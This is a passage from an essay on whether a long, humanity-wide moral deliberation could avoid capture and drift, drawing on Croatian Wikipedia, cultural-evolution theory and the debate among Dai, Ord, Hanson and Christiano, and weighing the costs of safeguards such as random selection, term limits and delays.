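Zarine Kharazian, one of the researchers who studied Croatian Wikipedia, discusses a similar mismatch in the Community Data Science Collective's *On The Challenges of Governing the Online Commons*. Many ideas for self-governing websites come from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that had shared resources such as grazing land and irrigation water for generations. Their members lived side by side and expected their children to inherit the land, so they had reason to look after it and protect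 their reputations. They were also fairly alike in wealth, skills and background. Ostrom had picked these communities because they had lasted when others failed. Members of online communities live all over the world, vary in commitment, often use false names and don't expect to pass the community on to their children. Kharazian therefore expects online communities to be more vulnerable to capture, and doubts that Ostrom's principles will work there without changes.

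A deliberation by all of humanity would resemble Ostrom's villages in that the participants' descendants would have to live with the result, but humanity is far more divided than a village. Like Ostrom, researchers who study old forums are selecting survivors, so they miss many of the worst failures, such as forums that collapsed in their third year.

Self-selection probably makes forums look worse than a planned deliberation would. People join a board because they already care about its subject, and on r/Brexit those who kept returning took sides more often than the rest. Organisers who invite people at random begin with a more balanced group, but they may also get fewer patient people. Wikipedia's most active editors were less toxic than others from their first comments, perhaps because the work attracts patient people.

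Forums lose dissenters because members can leave, so a deliberation that nobody could leave would keep them. But people living under the conclusions of a long reflection would have nowhere to go, whereas Croatian Wikipedia's dissenters could at least move to a neighbouring edition.

Little depends on who wins an argument on a forum, so people argue carelessly and drop out when they get bored. Higher stakes might reduce some of this behavior, but they would also attract more people who want to control the outcome. The evidence about capture therefore carries over better than the evidence about careless arguing and dropping out.

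Anonymity allowed one Croatian administrator to run about eighty false accounts. Organisers who checked identities could prevent this, but people who speak under their own names may be less honest. The Saudi authorities have imprisoned Wikipedia editors, and anyone whose government or employer can read every contribution has reason to keep unpopular views private. A deliberation under real names might therefore have fewer fake voters than a forum, but more people professing views they don't hold.

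Every forum also depends on a host that can overrule it, as Reddit did when it closed some boards, so forums are not a clean test of what people do when left to themselves. A higher authority can make recovery look easier than it would be elsewhere. The Croatian Wikipedia recovered with help from volunteers who had powers over all the editions, but nobody would have such powers over a deliberation by all of humanity. If the participants relied on AI systems to supply arguments and record results, the companies running those systems would be in much the same position as Reddit, able to interfere but with no duty to rescue anyone.

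A small group that deliberated in isolation would escape most political shocks, such as the American election of 2016, so Reddit's history makes such a group's prospects look worse than they are. A society-wide deliberation would be exposed to these shocks, because its participants would be the same people who were voting and fighting. It would also have no outsiders to check its conclusions, the way medical researchers checked those of Wikipedia's editors on homeopathy.

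The largest difference is time. Suppose, for illustration, that a community has a 1% chance of capture in each decade. Over 25 years, the chance is about 2.5%, so most communities would look safe. Over ten thousand years, it is above 99.99%. If every capture ended after about ten years, the community would still be free of capture roughly 99% of the time, but if any capture could become permanent, the deliberation would almost certainly fail. We can't tell from 25 years of records which case is closer to the truth.

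They may also be too short to show slow improvement. Toby Ord bases much of his optimism about the long reflection on humanity's moral progress over three thousand years, but in most 25-year stretches of that period, a researcher would probably have found no progress.

### Does competition keep values sound?

Dai's pessimism rests partly on a theory about where good habits of reasoning came from. He traces today's habits to the European Enlightenment and thinks they spread largely because societies that had them conquered others, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to catch up in living standards. Without that pressure, he expects them to decay or drift at random. If he is right, a safe and unhurried deliberation would remove the pressure that had kept people reasoning well.

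Vallinder's *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution* describes the kind of learning this theory relies on. In 1860, some explorers crossing Australia ran out of food, and a local Aboriginal group gave them bread made from a plant called nardoo. The explorers later found the plant and baked their own bread, but they didn't know the elaborate preparation that makes it safe to eat. They grew weaker, and some starved. No individual had to understand the chemistry for the right method to survive, because people tried things over many generations and copied what worked.

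Rules can spread in the same way. A group that punishes offenders can sustain almost any rule, including one that benefits nobody, so punishment explains why rules last but not why useful ones are common. Vallinder reports that the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson theorize that competition between groups did much to determine which rules survived, because groups with more cooperative rules outlasted the others.

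The economist Robin Hanson thinks this sorting has largely stopped for values. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay written after an interview with him, quotes his argument that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single dominant culture among the world's elites. He says cultures now rarely die out because of wealth and peace, while values change faster than before, mostly because activists win arguments rather than because the new values help a society survive. Hanson calls the result cultural drift and regards falling birth rates as its clearest symptom.

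In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, a podcast interview, the guest uses companies as a small-scale test. He argues that managers have strong incentives to maintain a good culture and the power to dismiss almost anyone, yet company cultures usually get worse. He says most innovation in an industry comes from better firms replacing worse ones, not from firms reforming themselves. The host, who had run several companies, remembered changing the culture of one mainly by replacing its staff, with ten of 110 employees still there a year later. This fits the finding that forums and wikis often change through turnover, though the recollections of two experienced men are weak evidence.

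Even if competition removes some values, it need not keep the good ones. Vallinder lists five ways one group's culture can displace another's: war, better survival in hard conditions, migration, higher birth rates, and imitation of successful groups. A society can win wars or have many children without having good values. Migration is better evidence, because people usually move where they expect a better life, but a society can be pleasant to live in because it exploits its neighbours. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* also notes an apparent circularity in Hanson's position. He wants to save some of his own values, such as the pursuit of truth, from being replaced by better adapted ones, but he blames resistance to such replacement for the problem.

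Christiano agrees that competition currently acts as a sanity check on deliberation and that losing it is scary. But he considers it an unreliable check and thinks careful people could replace it. They would look for choices that would make them lose to others in open competition, then ask whether they still endorsed those choices. He isn't sure that most people would be careful enough. As a compromise, he suggests keeping the safer forms of competition, so that countries would compete to be good places to live but not go to war.

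Forums offer a limited test of that compromise, because they compete for members without anyone being killed. The results are not encouraging. Among the men's boards, harsher movements overtook milder ones. When editors left Croatian Wikipedia in disgust, the administrators did not reform, and their remaining opponents had fewer votes. Competition for members rewards whatever attracts them, which may be good discussion or a shared enemy.

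Forums also lack the sort of pressure that killed the explorers and that leaves a village hungry if it has wrong ideas about nardoo. A forum with wrong ideas about women can keep growing, because its members earn their living elsewhere and running a website is cheap. If weak selection reliably made values worse, most old forums should be in a terrible state. Some are, but toxicity on the largest platforms stayed within roughly the same range for three decades, and English Wikipedia's articles on science improved. This counts against the strongest version of Hanson's theory but doesn't refute it, because forum members still live in societies where mistakes have consequences, and Wikipedia takes its facts from people who run experiments.

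### Could a long reflection happen at all?

Some critics think the long reflection would fail before anyone's values had time to drift. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker (2020) asked whether humanity could remove the risks to its survival without first making the momentous decisions that the reflection is supposed to prepare for. It might need a world government with authoritarian powers to stop people from pursuing their own interests. He also doubted that people could solve moral philosophy in a vacuum, and wondered why a society that could keep up a collective philosophy project for ten thousand years would want to stop. According to the EA Forum's wiki entry, the first objection suggests that it may make no sense to treat safety and reflection as separate stages if almost every step towards safety also closes off some options.

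In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), Hanson argued that society constantly makes changes that are irreversible in practice. Many small choices push in the same direction, and within a few decades nobody could undo the result without enormous effort. Preventing this for centuries would take far more control than preventing a nuclear war. Hanson also thought that living under such control would change people's values, because they would get used to a static world and come to regard it as right. If ending the long reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it, perhaps forever.

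Wikipedia gives this last objection some support. Its early rules remained central for well over a decade, and changing a rule usually requires support from about two-thirds of those who discuss it. People who join a community after its rules are in place may also take them for granted. So a period designed to keep humanity's options open could end with people no longer wanting those options.

Ord replied to Hanson in 2026, in the comments on Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction*. He said that neither he nor MacAskill had proposed forbidding all new technology until the long reflection ended, and he called that idea a straw man. Only radical steps would wait, such as building superintelligent AI or spreading through the galaxy. He also did not want a formal structure for the process, partly because it could increase the chance of getting stuck. He pointed out that humanity had made its moral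 progress so far without one.

Others made a similar reply in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an online discussion. One commenter suggested allowing changes that would be extremely hard to reverse and forbidding only those that nobody could reverse even in principle. Someone who appears to be Hanson replied that the line depends on how much sacrifice one will accept, and that if the limit is high enough, perhaps nothing except extinction is irreversible. Another commenter argued that even a never-ending reflection would be better than some alternatives, such as AI destroying humanity.

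Ord's version avoids much of the enforcement objection, because governments could more easily stop a few enormous projects than police every small change in society. But it leaves the small changes alone, so values would keep shifting throughout the reflection, and the plan depends on them shifting in a good direction. Ord thinks they will if humanity removes the traps it could get stuck in and allows enough time. One commenter on Dai's essay disputed the evidence for that optimism, arguing that machines made it cheaper to do without slaves and publicity made it more rewarding to appear kind. On this view, past moral improvement may be weak evidence about people's deeper values and may not continue.

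Dai hopes that long-run progress can continue, but he thinks the phrase "long reflection" wrongly suggests that people mainly lack time to think. He says that people are bad at philosophy and don't realise it, that they compete for status while discussing morality, and that flattery or a plausible argument can lead them badly astray. Time alone might not fix these flaws, and any of them could send the process off course near the beginning. Ord replied that such traps would probably develop slowly enough for people to learn about them and avoid them. On Croatian Wikipedia, the trap did develop slowly. Editors complained about it for thirteen years but lacked the power to fix it.

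Another critic worries that a long reflection would also halt economic growth. Without growth, one person can gain only at another's expense, so people have more reason to use moral arguments to win disputes over money and power, and less reason to argue honestly. Ord's narrower proposal would allow ordinary growth to continue, at least until it required one of the forbidden technologies.

### Who decides what counts as bad drift?

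Rules could prevent some harmful changes in values, but someone has to decide which changes are harmful. One critic of the long reflection illustrates the problem with a person who dislikes posting on Facebook and complains of having less say as a result. Suppose a powerful AI system is keeping the world stable while humanity reflects. To correct this unfairness and every similar one, it would have to understand how reflection ought to go so well that it could probably work out the answer itself, and people would only be working towards a conclusion it already knew. If it left the unfairness alone, the people who posted most might have the most influence over the future.

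A commenter on Dai's essay ran into the same difficulty. The commenter proposed an alarm that would go off if nearly everyone came to hold values that people in 2026 would hate, since that might mean some extreme ideology had taken over. But the commenter immediately saw that if an earlier civilisation had installed the same alarm, it would have gone off when people stopped thinking that wives must obey their husbands.

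Vallinder proposes keeping only procedures fixed, such as free speech and protection against any one country dominating the rest, and letting values compete within them. People can often agree on a procedure when they disagree about what it should produce. Someone can see that a vote involving eighty fake accounts is unfair without having an opinion on the disputed articles. The rules against capture that take the least effort are procedural, and they require few assumptions about which values are good.

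But they prevent only the cruder failures. English Wikipedia's dispute over the Holocaust in Poland showed that nobody can stop polite, patient distortion without judging what is true or good. Even a bare procedure builds in answers to some moral questions. For instance, a rule of one vote per living adult gives no votes to animals, children or future people, although how much they matter is among the questions a long reflection is supposed to settle.

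So organisers can't avoid the dilemma, but they can choose how much to assume. The stricter the rules, the more the outcome comes from the people who wrote them rather than from whoever is persistent, numerous or persuasive.

### Would people accept the result?

Agreement on a procedure would help only if people also accepted outcomes they disliked. In 2022, researchers surveyed about 1,000 Americans on eight moral questions, including abortion, eating meat and closed borders. Respondents disagreed strongly, and more than 80% thought they were unlikely to change their minds within ten years. Most who did not consider early abortion immoral said they would keep that view even given strong evidence that the fetus was conscious.

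The researchers then asked how far people agreed that good social policy comes from each of seven sources, including elected representatives, world-class experts, a debate between well-meaning experts who disagree, thinking about an issue for a very long time, and friends and family. They asked again about an imagined future in which everyone is much cleverer than the cleverest people alive, better educated than today's professors, and determined to find the best solution. Average agreement rose, but it fell when respondents had to assume that the process reached the opposite of their own view, and fell further when the example was abortion. Even then, average agreement remained positive for every source except friends and family.

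This is mildly encouraging for the proposals, because it suggests that people can value a fair process for more than its results. But most respondents also expected these processes to reach conclusions closer to their own views, and those who expected this more strongly tended to approve more. The researchers acknowledge that survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. The sample was not representative of Americans, let alone humanity, and the researchers did not ask about AI.

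The imagined future also makes acceptance easier than it would be in practice, because people on the losing side defer to a population of benevolent geniuses, whereas real losers have to defer to neighbours they consider mistaken. Some of Wikipedia's "pro-fringe" editors left or kept fighting after repeated losses, and they had much less at stake than someone who thinks abortion is murder and learns that AI systems will permit it forever.

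### What would safeguards cost?

The organisers of a long deliberation could adopt several safeguards against the failures seen on forums. Each has drawbacks, and there is little direct evidence of how well most would work over decades.

Organizers would first have to decide who may join. Random invitations prevent a faction from filling the group with its own members, and inviting new people at intervals prevents the first participants from becoming a permanent elite. Representative groups are expensive, though, and many of the people invited will refuse or drop out. Random selection also excludes people who have thought about a question for years, unless they can take part as witnesses. An open forum would let them in, but it would also let in people trying to manipulate the result.

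Fixed terms of office would make it harder for a few people to monopolise power, as the Croatian administrators did. They would also force out experienced people, which matters because long-standing Wikipedia editors make fewer rule changes that others reject. Officials who rotate may come to depend on permanent staff, who then hold the real power without being listed as leaders. AI assistants could easily become that staff. Vallinder notes that the deaths of leaders have been an important source of change in authoritarian states, and that an advanced AI system would not age or die. Term limits would therefore have to cover the AI systems as well, perhaps by regularly replacing them with systems from different developers.

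Participants also need somewhere to appeal if their own officials are the problem. The appeal body should choose its own members and have its own access to the evidence, since the Croatian group controlled the people who could investigate fake user accounts. But a body that can overrule every group is the most valuable one to capture, and it may misunderstand disputes in languages or traditions its members don't know. If the deliberation includes everybody, no appeal body can be wholly outside it.

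Several groups working in parallel could partly solve this, because each could examine the others' conduct. They would also show how much the result depends on chance. If five groups each chose one of two answers at random, all five would agree only one time in sixteen, so unanimous agreement would suggest more than luck. The answer could still be wrong, because the groups might share a prejudice or have used the same AI assistant. To keep the groups independent, organisers would have to limit contact between them, which would also deprive each group of the others' best arguments. Vallinder describes a more open version in early modern Europe. The continent was politically divided, so a scholar persecuted by one ruler could move to another state, but scholars everywhere could read one another's work in Latin.

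People who choose their own group may sort themselves by opinion, as some editors did among the Balkan Wikipedias. Organisers could assign members at random instead, but then people who hated their group could not leave. With either method, somebody would have to decide what happens when the groups disagree. Yudkowsky's answer is to leave such questions open and wait, but that does not work when a decision cannot be delayed.

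To stop early rules from becoming entrenched, organisers could make each one expire unless later members renewed it. They could stagger the dates so that members didn't have to reconsider every rule at once. But reviews take time away from the questions people came to discuss, and they reopen protections that everyone relies on. A faction would also know years in advance when a rule against false accounts was due to expire. Keeping the old rule in force until members agreed on a replacement would be safer, but it would bring back much of the entrenchment. Reviewers would also need to examine how officials had applied each rule, because on Wikipedia practice changed a great deal while the wording stayed the same.

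The final safeguard is to delay any irreversible step. This protects against errors the organisers didn't foresee, because people can still correct a bad conclusion they haven't acted on. The delay has to be longer than the time a community needs to recover, and five years would not have been enough on Croatian Wikipedia.

Waiting might make little difference in the very long run. Christiano guessed, in a discussion of when to settle other star systems, that each year of delay would lose about a billionth of the future's value, or about a millionth over a thousand years. But people alive now might die of diseases that a postponed technology could have cured. A disaster might also happen during the wait, which is why Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first. If the chance of one were 0.1% a year, the risk over a century would be nearly 10%.

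Delay also needs enforcement, because anyone who ignores it could gain a permanent advantage. Christiano favours restricting some kinds of binding commitment that AI may make possible, so that people can't lock in views they might later regret. Yet countries may need binding commitments to stop fighting over the future while they deliberate. Somebody would have to decide, before the deliberation ended, which commitments to allow.
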